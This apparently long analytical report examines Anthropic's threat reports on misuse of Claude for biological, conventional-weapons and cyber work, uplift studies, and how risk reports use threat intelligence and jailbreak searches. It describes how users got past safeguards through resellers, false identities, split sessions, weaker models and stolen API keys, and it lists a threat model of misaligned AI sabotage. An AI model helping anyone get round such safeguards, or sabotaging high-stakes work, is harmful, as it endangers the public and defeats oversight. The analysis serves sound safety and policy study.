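Vetting doesn't reliably reveal intent either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. A scientist in that position could honestly describe a peaceful project and pass the check. Checking qualifications would not have screened out the people in Anthropic's cases, who were all working scientists.

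Checking users' countries or employers might have excluded them, but Anthropic's regional rules already barred users in unsupported countries, and they got in through resellers, disguised locations and false identities. Trusted access would add protection only if its checks were harder to fool, and only for the models it covered. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the reseller accessed Opus 5 with an account created from a random email address.

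In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, Andrew Weber said that only trusted researchers should have access to tools this capable. Weber was responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons and that their scientists should not have such help. Because his argument is about excluding particular states, it depends less on judging an individual scientist's intentions. Excluding those states would also shut out scientists there whose work is harmless.

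Anthropic was already moving in this direction before it published the cases. HLTH reported in June that selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards relaxed. In September, Anthropic announced a biology access programme for Mythos 5.1, developed with the US government. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it later invited life scientists to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic found most of the five cases in May, so they may have influenced these decisions, but it also had other reasons, including doubts about what the newer models could do.

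### Thirty days of research by state institutions

Anthropic also searched beyond its chosen cases, through 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions", and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes.

Anthropic reports the innocent activity it found here as well as the suspicious, which developers rarely do. Most of the linked projects were harmless, so a link to such an institution is a poor sign of dangerous work by itself. But Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 projects had dual-use potential, so readers can't estimate the proportion. Nor does it say whether the 35 include the five published cases. The true number of projects could be higher, because resellers hide who their customers are and some services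 keep no content for Anthropic to search.

Anthropic says of the researchers that it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It also withholds specific agents and techniques, although it names chikungunya and the other virus groups. It concludes that scientists connected with states of concern routinely evade its access controls to do significant dual-use research, but it explicitly does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat with uplift from Claude.

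### Disagreement among biosecurity experts

Weber, who reviewed the report before its release, went much further than Anthropic, telling the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance. She saw it as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens. The Times article does not say whether either saw evidence that Anthropic left out of the published version.

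Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens were endemic in parts of the world and already threatened public health, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. This reasoning applies well to the viruses but less well to the venom toxins.

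Koblentz also disputed the importance of the military institute in the chikungunya case, since the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its own troops. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, but he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. His concern is narrower than the one Koblentz answered, because it depends on the institution and the type of experiment together. Neither would prove much alone, and together they are a better reason to investigate than to conclude that the research was meant for weapons.

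The users' secrecy is similarly ambiguous. Koblentz thought it could indicate a weapons programme, or simply scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to obtain the help that American and European colleagues already have. Anyone in an unsupported country must hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it reveals little about their purpose. Sending the most sensitive requests to a more permissive model is somewhat more suspicious, though a frustrated scientist with a harmless project might do that too.

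To decide the matter, Koblentz would want to see each researcher's publications, funding and institutional links, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic may have some of this material, and the authorities it shared findings with may have more. The public has almost none, because Anthropic withheld the names needed for such a check to protect people who may have done nothing wrong.

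Anthropic deserved praise for noticing the activity and making it public, in the view of Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. He was more worried that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary, because no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security.

### What the press reported

Several news outlets left out Anthropic's uncertainty about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made a similar claim in its headline, as did Leong's article. But ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) did report that Anthropic did not assert any intention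 to harm.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also included that caveat but misapplied another sentence. Anthropic had written that evaluations provide evidence of capability but cannot show that anybody would use that capability to develop biological weapons. CBS News attributed this limitation to the five cases, which Anthropic had offered as a different kind of evidence because evaluations are limited in this way.

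Anthropic's classifier blocked requests in real time in only one of the five cases, but many of these reports used the word "blocked", which suggests that the safeguards stopped the research. The bird flu researcher received weeks of help, and the orthopoxvirus application was complete after an hour. Anthropic eventually banned accounts, but anyone who read only the headlines would overestimate both the danger of the research and the strength of the safeguards.

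### Conventional weapons

The purpose is clearer in Anthropic's six cases of conventional weapons work. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. People used Claude to develop software or designs for weapons in four cases, and for procurement or intelligence gathering in the other two.

The Yemeni group, GTG-87001, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software. The members ran several instances of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or reviewing another instance's work. Anthropic says only that the group was in northern Yemen, but Volz thought the context made clear that it belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

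Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group concealed what the software was for and, like the Iranian spyware developer, split the work across sessions.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours the members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The fault could have been in the hardware, so the failure doesn't show that Claude's contribution was poor. By the time of the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

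Anthropic says the actors in all four development cases already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware, so Claude helped mainly by speeding up their software work. One Chinese actor produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another, whom Anthropic judged to be a defence researcher, built software for choosing which air defences to suppress first, and partway through the project changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

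A small team of Russian freelancers designed a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards and tested the swarm in simulation, but Anthropic does not report that it flew. The team claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded it, which Anthropic could not verify. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who saw only those eight would have found nothing about weapons.

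Procurement is even harder to detect. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchasing documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, and his briefings to his director openly described how to evade European trade controls. But most of his requests concerned prices, tenders and suppliers, and Anthropic says each looked mundane by itself. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but these are unlikely to block an email asking for a quote.

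## Counts of banned accounts and the question of uplift

Besides its case studies of unusual misuse, Anthropic has published an analysis of a broader sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

The 832 accounts are a non-random subset of those Anthropic banned for such activity that year. Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts whose records had enough detail to classify what the user had done. They don't give the total number of bans, so the share the sample covers is unknown. Selecting for detailed records probably favours busy users and people working with coding agents, whose sessions leave long records of commands. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but the proportion among all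 banned accounts may be lower.

For each account, Anthropic wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the user's methods from it and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database that security teams use to describe attacks in common terms. The database sorts attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or removing data from it. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics, and users had used Claude for a median of 16 techniques per account.

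| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and related tools | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

The 67.3 per cent figure represents 560 accounts. The category includes viruses, but also custom scripts and tools that manage large numbers of online accounts automatically, so 560 is not the number of people who made viruses.

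Only 54 accounts had used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a breached network. Attackers may prefer to do that work themselves or with other tools. Anthropic could also have kept the number low by banning many accounts while their users were still preparing an attack.

### Telling high-risk actors apart

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that someone who builds working malware would receive a substantial score even if nobody has found a victim. They acknowledge that their scores therefore measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

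Lateral movement was the clearest sign of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because someone already moving through a victim's network tends to get more points for impact.

The number of techniques an actor used was a much poorer guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score mainly to the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack.

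Technical skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that the actors who get the most uplift are not necessarily more skilled than others. But the score is a doubtful measure of uplift, because it includes a judgement of how much Claude contributed without a comparison to what the same person could have done without Claude.

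### More risk or better detection

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. The mix of techniques changed less. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent. The development of malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent.

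Guru and colleagues conclude that more actors are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores, but they don't estimate how much.

Better detection alone could increase both the number of bans and the share of them that are higher-risk. Suppose that 400 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts misuse a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the developer bans 200 of the low-risk accounts and 100 of the higher-risk ones. It then gets better at recognising attacks on live networks, and in the second half it bans 200 low-risk accounts and 250 higher-risk ones. Total bans have risen by half and the higher-risk share has gone from 33 to 56 per cent, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

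Anthropic improved its detection during the year, for example after the extortion campaign of August 2025. Guru and colleagues answer that they also saw more actors, including people with little skill, ask for help inside live networks. That observation comes from the same banned accounts, so a change in detection could also explain it. A better test would be to count only the accounts that the March 2025 detection methods would have caught and see whether the higher-risk share still rises.

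### Accounts, networks and people

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks, or about two a month. The total includes influence operations, scams and surveillance as well as hacking. It covers only networks that OpenAI reported, so it also depends on what the company decided to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added two Chinese campaigns in June but gave no new total.

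Comparing the 40 networks with Anthropic's 832 accounts can't show which company has more misuse, because one network can have many accounts and one actor can have thousands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In a similar campaign against OpenAI's models, the requests came from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI could not tell whether a single actor was behind them all. These campaigns tried to copy models, but hackers who break into computer networks can open several accounts too. Guru and colleagues nevertheless use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. Thieves who use customers' stolen keys may not appear in a count of bans.

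### OpenAI and Anthropic on uplift

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions about what attackers gain from AI. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capability from its models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals.

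Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. OpenAI asked whether its models had given actors anything they could not have obtained from public sources. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. If one person uses AI to carry out a well-known attack in a week, when it once took ten people a month, he has gained no novel capability in OpenAI's sense but has received very large uplift in Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition is more useful for a safety case because victims suffer the same harm whether or not the method is new.

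Anthropic also claims that the campaigns it described would have required specialist knowledge a year earlier. If AI now supplies that knowledge to people who lack it, it lets them do things they could not do before, as well as work faster.

The date also matters, because models improved quickly in the eleven months between the two statements. On one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that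 rate, the length would almost quadruple in eleven months.

But Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion by August 2025, when it said that a lone extortionist with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. OpenAI published its more reassuring judgement two months later, so newer models can't be the whole explanation.

The product probably made a difference. OpenAI said that nobody had used its models to run the Russian-speaking malware developer's tools, whereas Claude Code had run commands inside the networks of the extortionist's victims. An agent that does the work saves an attacker far more labour than a chatbot that writes code for him to try. Guru and colleagues found similar risk scores whether people used Claude through a chat window, a coding agent or their own software, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation because the scores do not compare anyone's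 results with and without AI.

The companies were also describing different people. In October 2025, OpenAI described one group of Chinese-speaking hackers as technically competent but unsophisticated, and said they mainly wanted to do their existing work more efficiently. Anthropic based its claim on the most notable cases it had found. If most attackers gain a little and a few gain a great deal, both companies could be right about the people they described. OpenAI may also have missed some of the gains. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that when actors use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use a particular one, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

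OpenAI's threat reports of June, August and October 2026 cover only influence operations, so they don't update its judgement on hacking. But OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity action plan that malicious actors use AI to develop malware faster and increase the scale of their operations, and that they don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. This is consistent with its October 2025 statement but puts more emphasis on the harm that faster versions of old methods can do.

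### Verizon's reading of the same data

Verizon's annual report on data breaches used 11 months of Anthropic's account data and reached a conclusion closer to OpenAI's. It described AI's impact as mainly "operational", meaning that attackers automate and expand techniques that defenders already know how to detect. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon added that its judgement might already be obsolete (CGTN, 2026).

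However, the method makes novelty hard to find. ATT&CK lists techniques that people have already seen, and all 13,873 observations fitted its categories. Guru and colleagues point out that it has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next. An analyst could therefore record such an attack as 30 familiar techniques and miss what was new about it.

Verizon's finding doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's, because both depend on the accounts that Anthropic caught and chose to classify.

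### Evidence from outside the developers

Researchers who study criminals' forums have found much less change. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and finds little evidence that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Skilled members used AI for ordinary programming jobs such as checking for errors, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. AI had made the most difference where criminals had already automated much of the work, as with social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

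Beginners have options without AI, since criminals have long been able to buy tools, rent hijacked computers or pay someone else to break into a network. If a beginner could have rented the same attack, a model that helps him write it adds less than their conversation suggests. However, Hughes and colleagues did not study state groups or serious organised crime, and an operator who works alone with a coding agent has less reason to ask a forum for help.

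Controlled experiments can measure uplift more directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

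The differences were generally too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

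RAND's next study had a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person did little more than step in when a process froze.

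This supports both the date and the product as explanations for the companies' disagreement. The participants used chatbots from 2025, whereas the later test used newer models that could run commands themselves. The later test shows what the agent can do, but not how many novices would succeed with it, because RAND did not repeat the trial with people. Also, nobody was defending the simulated systems. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests of this kind leave out.

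A hacking competition provides a rougher comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that about 73 per cent of the teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. However, teams entered either with AI or without it, so those with AI may already have been more capable or more committed.

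For states, saving expert labour with AI may matter more than helping beginners. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argued that governments have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects through hacking, partly because they could not assemble enough experts. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage. If this forecast is right, AI will provide a kind of uplift that trials with novices would not detect.

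This evidence favours OpenAI's judgement for the chatbots of mid-2025 and makes Anthropic's more plausible for the coding agents of 2026. Anthropic's claim that the gap has "collapsed" is still stronger than the evidence, because nobody has shown that lone operators in general now match state groups against defended networks.

### A simple estimate of added harm

A short formula shows which part of this evidence a risk assessment can take from threat reports:

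Added harmful successes per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success

It is cruder than Clymer and colleagues' calculation because it considers only whether safeguards block misuse, not how long they delay it, and leaves out the size of the damage.

As an illustration not based on any real model, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, 10 per cent get past the safeguards, and AI raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. AI then adds 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. With 60 attempts, it adds 0.12 a year. With 20 attempts of which 50 per cent get past the safeguards, it adds 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

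Threat reports can help a developer estimate the number of misuse attempts, because each operation it finds is at least one attempt. They can also help estimate the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, since some cases describe what the model refused and what the actor obtained anyway. Both estimates are rough, because the developer has to allow for misuse it missed and for attackers who try again after a refusal.

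A developer that mistakes better detection for more misuse could move its estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the developer starts with the estimate of 0.04 and then its bans triple. If attempts have tripled, the estimate should rise to 0.12. But if there are still 20 attempts and the developer is catching more of them before they do harm, the estimate should fall below 0.04 because fewer get past the safeguards.

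The increase in an actor's chance of success from using AI is the hardest figure to obtain. It requires comparing an actor who has AI with the same actor without it, and a developer's logs cover only the first case. Logs may show that Claude wrote the encryption for a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write it himself, but not whether he would otherwise have bought the code, used another company's model or given up.

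Aguirre and colleagues made that comparison in a trial and measured a difference of 18 percentage points among novices. Using 18 points instead of 2 in the formula would raise the first estimate from 0.04 to 0.36. But half of the participants with AI had met refusals, so the 18 points already include some of the effect of the safeguards, and multiplying by the share that get past them would count that effect twice. The trial also simulated an attack on an easy target, which is weak evidence of the chance of success against a company with a security team.

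People who attack only because AI has made it feasible need to be counted separately. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 3 to 5 per cent for those who would have attacked anyway. For a newcomer, who would not otherwise have tried, AI adds the full 5 percentage points. If the 40 extra attempts in the 60-attempt example all came from newcomers, the result would be 0.24 instead of 0.12. This difference matters in practice because RAND found that AI mostly helped novices get started.

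Trials can also find no benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. The work was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result applies to the models of mid-2025 and doesn't show that later ones are safe.

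For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and recommended shared libraries of tasks, among other remedies. Shared tasks would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears, which researchers would have to do often. Aguirre and colleagues published their trial's results on 28 May 2026, and by 25 June Sperisen and colleagues had shown that a publicly available agent could solve the attacks that almost no one in the trial had solved.

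## What Anthropic's safeguards and risk reports did with the findings

Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case in its September 2026 threat report to strengthen its safeguards, but it specifies the change for only some of them. It reports adding a classifier and a new detection method after the extortion campaign of August 2025, and classifiers for explosives and weapons development after the conventional weapons cases. It also says that new safeguards and training draw on the cases of Chinese political surveillance. In the biological cases, it banned the accounts and argued for trusted access.

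Anthropic planned to learn from incidents well before most of these cases. Its web page about changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces a non-binding plan from October 2024 to update its classifiers regularly with findings from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming. The plan makes the general claim more believable, but it also makes it harder to credit an update to any one investigation.

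The broadest change is that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason is that hacking campaigns and weapons projects may consist of requests that each look harmless. The other is that Anthropic had seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

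This is the clearest link in Anthropic's formal documents between real attacks and a safeguard. But the cases in the September threat report can't fully explain the safeguard, because Anthropic had finished an internal study of data retention by 2 April 2026 and didn't find most of the biological cases until May.

### Evidence that the changes worked

Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards but gives no figures, so readers have to judge the changes by what happened next. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates committed much the same crime as the 2025 extortionist, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks. The classifier built after the 2025 case therefore did not quickly stop all such activity, though it may have stopped other criminals or helped Anthropic find these.

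Anthropic could test the classifier by running it on the logs of the 2025 campaign. Suppose it raised an alarm on the third day of a 30-day campaign against 17 organisations. If the attacks were evenly spread, a ban that day would have spared all but one or two of the organisations. Anthropic would also need to run the classifier on the logs of legitimate security testers, because a classifier that flags everybody would pass the first test.

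Bans have the weakest record. The operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform returned within days of being banned, and people using stolen keys have no account of their own to ban.

### What the policy requires of a risk report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover Anthropic's models and activities up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must explain how Anthropic chose the catastrophic risks it assesses and give evidence of what its models can do and how they behave. It must also describe the safeguards, discuss how well they work, state how much risk remains and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must disclose any noteworthy change or lapse in its safeguards since the previous report and explain what it meant for the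 risk.

The policy does not specifically require findings from misuse investigations. Anthropic has to include anything material to its analysis, which could cover such findings, but it doesn't have to list the investigations it considered and explain why they didn't change its conclusions. If a case is omitted, an outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic considered it.

Every report must cover at least four threat models:

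- **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons:** AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons:** AI replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** AI systems with access to sensitive assets carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
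- **Automated research and development:** AI replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of researchers, above all in AI itself.

In the policy's discussion of non-novel weapons, Anthropic commits to using threat intelligence, along with red-teaming and bug bounties, to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks.

### Why the hacking cases have no rating to change

Cyberattack is not one of the four risks rated in the risk reports, so they contain no cyber rating that the extortion campaign of August 2025 or the GTG-1002 espionage campaign could have affected, even if both were as serious as Anthropic says. The ratings are all "low" or "very low", but they don't cover the risk of another such campaign.

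Other Anthropic rules may apply. Its usage policy prohibits cyberattacks, and its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The gap is in the risk reports, where Anthropic argues that its activities as a whole are acceptably safe.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company prioritizes risks that have high likelihood and very high potential damage, and in which AI plays a clear role. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. An appendix mentions threat intelligence about cyberattacks as useful research that falls outside these priorities.

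By that standard, excluding the extortion case is easy to defend. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the theft of data from 17 organisations is far less severe. Anthropic also argued in February that defences are easier to build against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

Anthropic's later findings weaken parts of this reasoning. It concluded from how the Russian group GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware that capable attackers could, at least in theory, outpace defenders. In September it also claimed that AI had collapsed the gap between individuals and state-sponsored groups, which, if correct, is a specific reason to expect the historical pattern to change. Together, these findings are a good reason for Anthropic to defend the exclusion again in its next risk report, though neither shows that AI-assisted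 hacking could cause a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd "even now" to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models, while accepting that hacking might not be catastrophic enough by itself. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* called cyber the biggest driver of change in a document that has no chapter on it. Most of that influence seems to have come from evaluations. Tests before release convinced Anthropic that its Mythos models were a large advance in hacking ability, so it kept them from general release. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more classifiers.

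### Two activities called threat intelligence

The February chapter on non-novel weapons makes an inability case for weaker models and a control case for more capable ones. The weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, have the basic protections of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and Anthropic argues that they could not give much help even to an attacker with full access to them. The more capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have the stronger protections of ASL-3, and the argument for their safety depends on those protections.

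The capability evidence includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, compared with 42 per cent for those using Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for those using Claude Opus 4, both without safeguards. Opus 4's score was about 2.5 times the control group's, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out the need for it.

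Threat intelligence is one of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Here it means paying outside vendors to search the deep and dark web for jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, black markets that sell jailbreaks, and leaked API keys. The vendors look especially for keys from organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers.

Anthropic's threat reports come from different work, in which its own investigators read the logs of suspicious accounts. The public version of the February chapter cites none of those investigations. The redacted passages may cite some, but Anthropic had few relevant cases to cite, because those published by then mostly concerned hacking, fraud and propaganda. The inclusion of "threat intelligence" among the mitigations is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had tested its risk estimate against real cases of misuse.

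Anthropic listed threat intelligence in its May 2025 safeguards report. It appears again in *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training make known weapons, but still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", as it had in February. When a model's abilities grow but its risk rating stays the same, the rating depends more heavily on the safeguards.

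System cards are also less suited to findings about misuse than the risk reports are. A card comes out with its model, so it can draw on the public's misuse of earlier models but not of the new one. The risk reports cover all of Anthropic's models at intervals, so they can include misuse that happened after a model's release.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

In the February report, Anthropic uses threat intelligence mainly to argue from the absence of findings. It had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched its stronger classifiers in May 2025, and its vendors had not found one in private spaces. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to say whether the vendors found none because there were none or because they had failed to get into the spaces where people might share them.

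How much the result is worth depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If P is the chance, before the search, that a private jailbreak exists, and d is the chance that the search would find it if it did, then

Chance that one exists after a failed search = P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

If there is initially a 50 per cent chance that a jailbreak exists, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 44 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance of finding an existing jailbreak, but to 9 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance. Anthropic's caveat means, in effect, that it does not know how likely its own search was to find one.

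Repeated searches help if they cover different places. Ten independent searches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would lower the 50 per cent to about 10 per cent, but ten visits to the same forums would lower it much less. Anthropic could estimate d by having someone offer a decoy jailbreak on these markets and checking whether the vendors reported it.

The starting chance may also be higher than 50 per cent. More than 100 hackers a month took part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. They and other red-teamers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. If skilled people can find jailbreaks for a reward, others have probably found some and not reported them. If the starting chance is 80 per cent, the weaker search lowers it to 76 per cent.

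The search for publicly known jailbreaks is much better evidence. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if anyone could readily find it with an internet search, so its own searches should have found most of them. Anthropic considers these jailbreaks an attacker's most likely route, and the search is fairly good evidence that this route was closed.

Anthropic has other reasons to doubt that an attacker would buy a private jailbreak. The seller would have to find buyers who would not report it for the bounty, the attacker would have to be one of them, and buying it would increase his risk of detection. These points are sensible but depend on prices. A seller with several discreet buyers might earn more than $45,000, and Anthropic says evidence of higher prices would cast doubt on the bounty's effectiveness.

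Anthropic reports that, in limited testing, many of the known jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially. If this holds generally, even an attacker with a private jailbreak would get less help than expected from the model's test scores.

### Stolen access to exempt accounts

The February report also assumes that a dangerous actor probably won't gain access through a trusted user, for example by stealing the API key of a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. Anthropic called this "unlikely, though not implausible". It relied on vetting these customers, setting security requirements for them, monitoring their use and watching for leaked keys.

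The September 2026 cases show that criminals routinely steal and use customers' keys, but Anthropic does not report that any of the stolen keys were exempt from the biological classifiers. The thieves wanted data and money. Exempt customers should also be harder to steal from than ordinary ones if the security requirements work.

There are enough exempt users that some theft is still quite likely. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. If each of those users had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a login or key in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would is 63 per cent. Anthropic's conclusion would have to rest on a thief being unlikely to do all three of the following: notice that the access was exempt, want a biological weapon, and use the model for weeks without anyone intervening. The last of these looks a little easier than it did in February, because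 a ShinyHunters affiliate used an ordinary customer's key for three weeks.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key in April 2026. They could access models including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks before Anthropic learned about the incident, which it then contained within 90 minutes. Nobody accessed the model weights or customer data.

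A much larger gap had existed since May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

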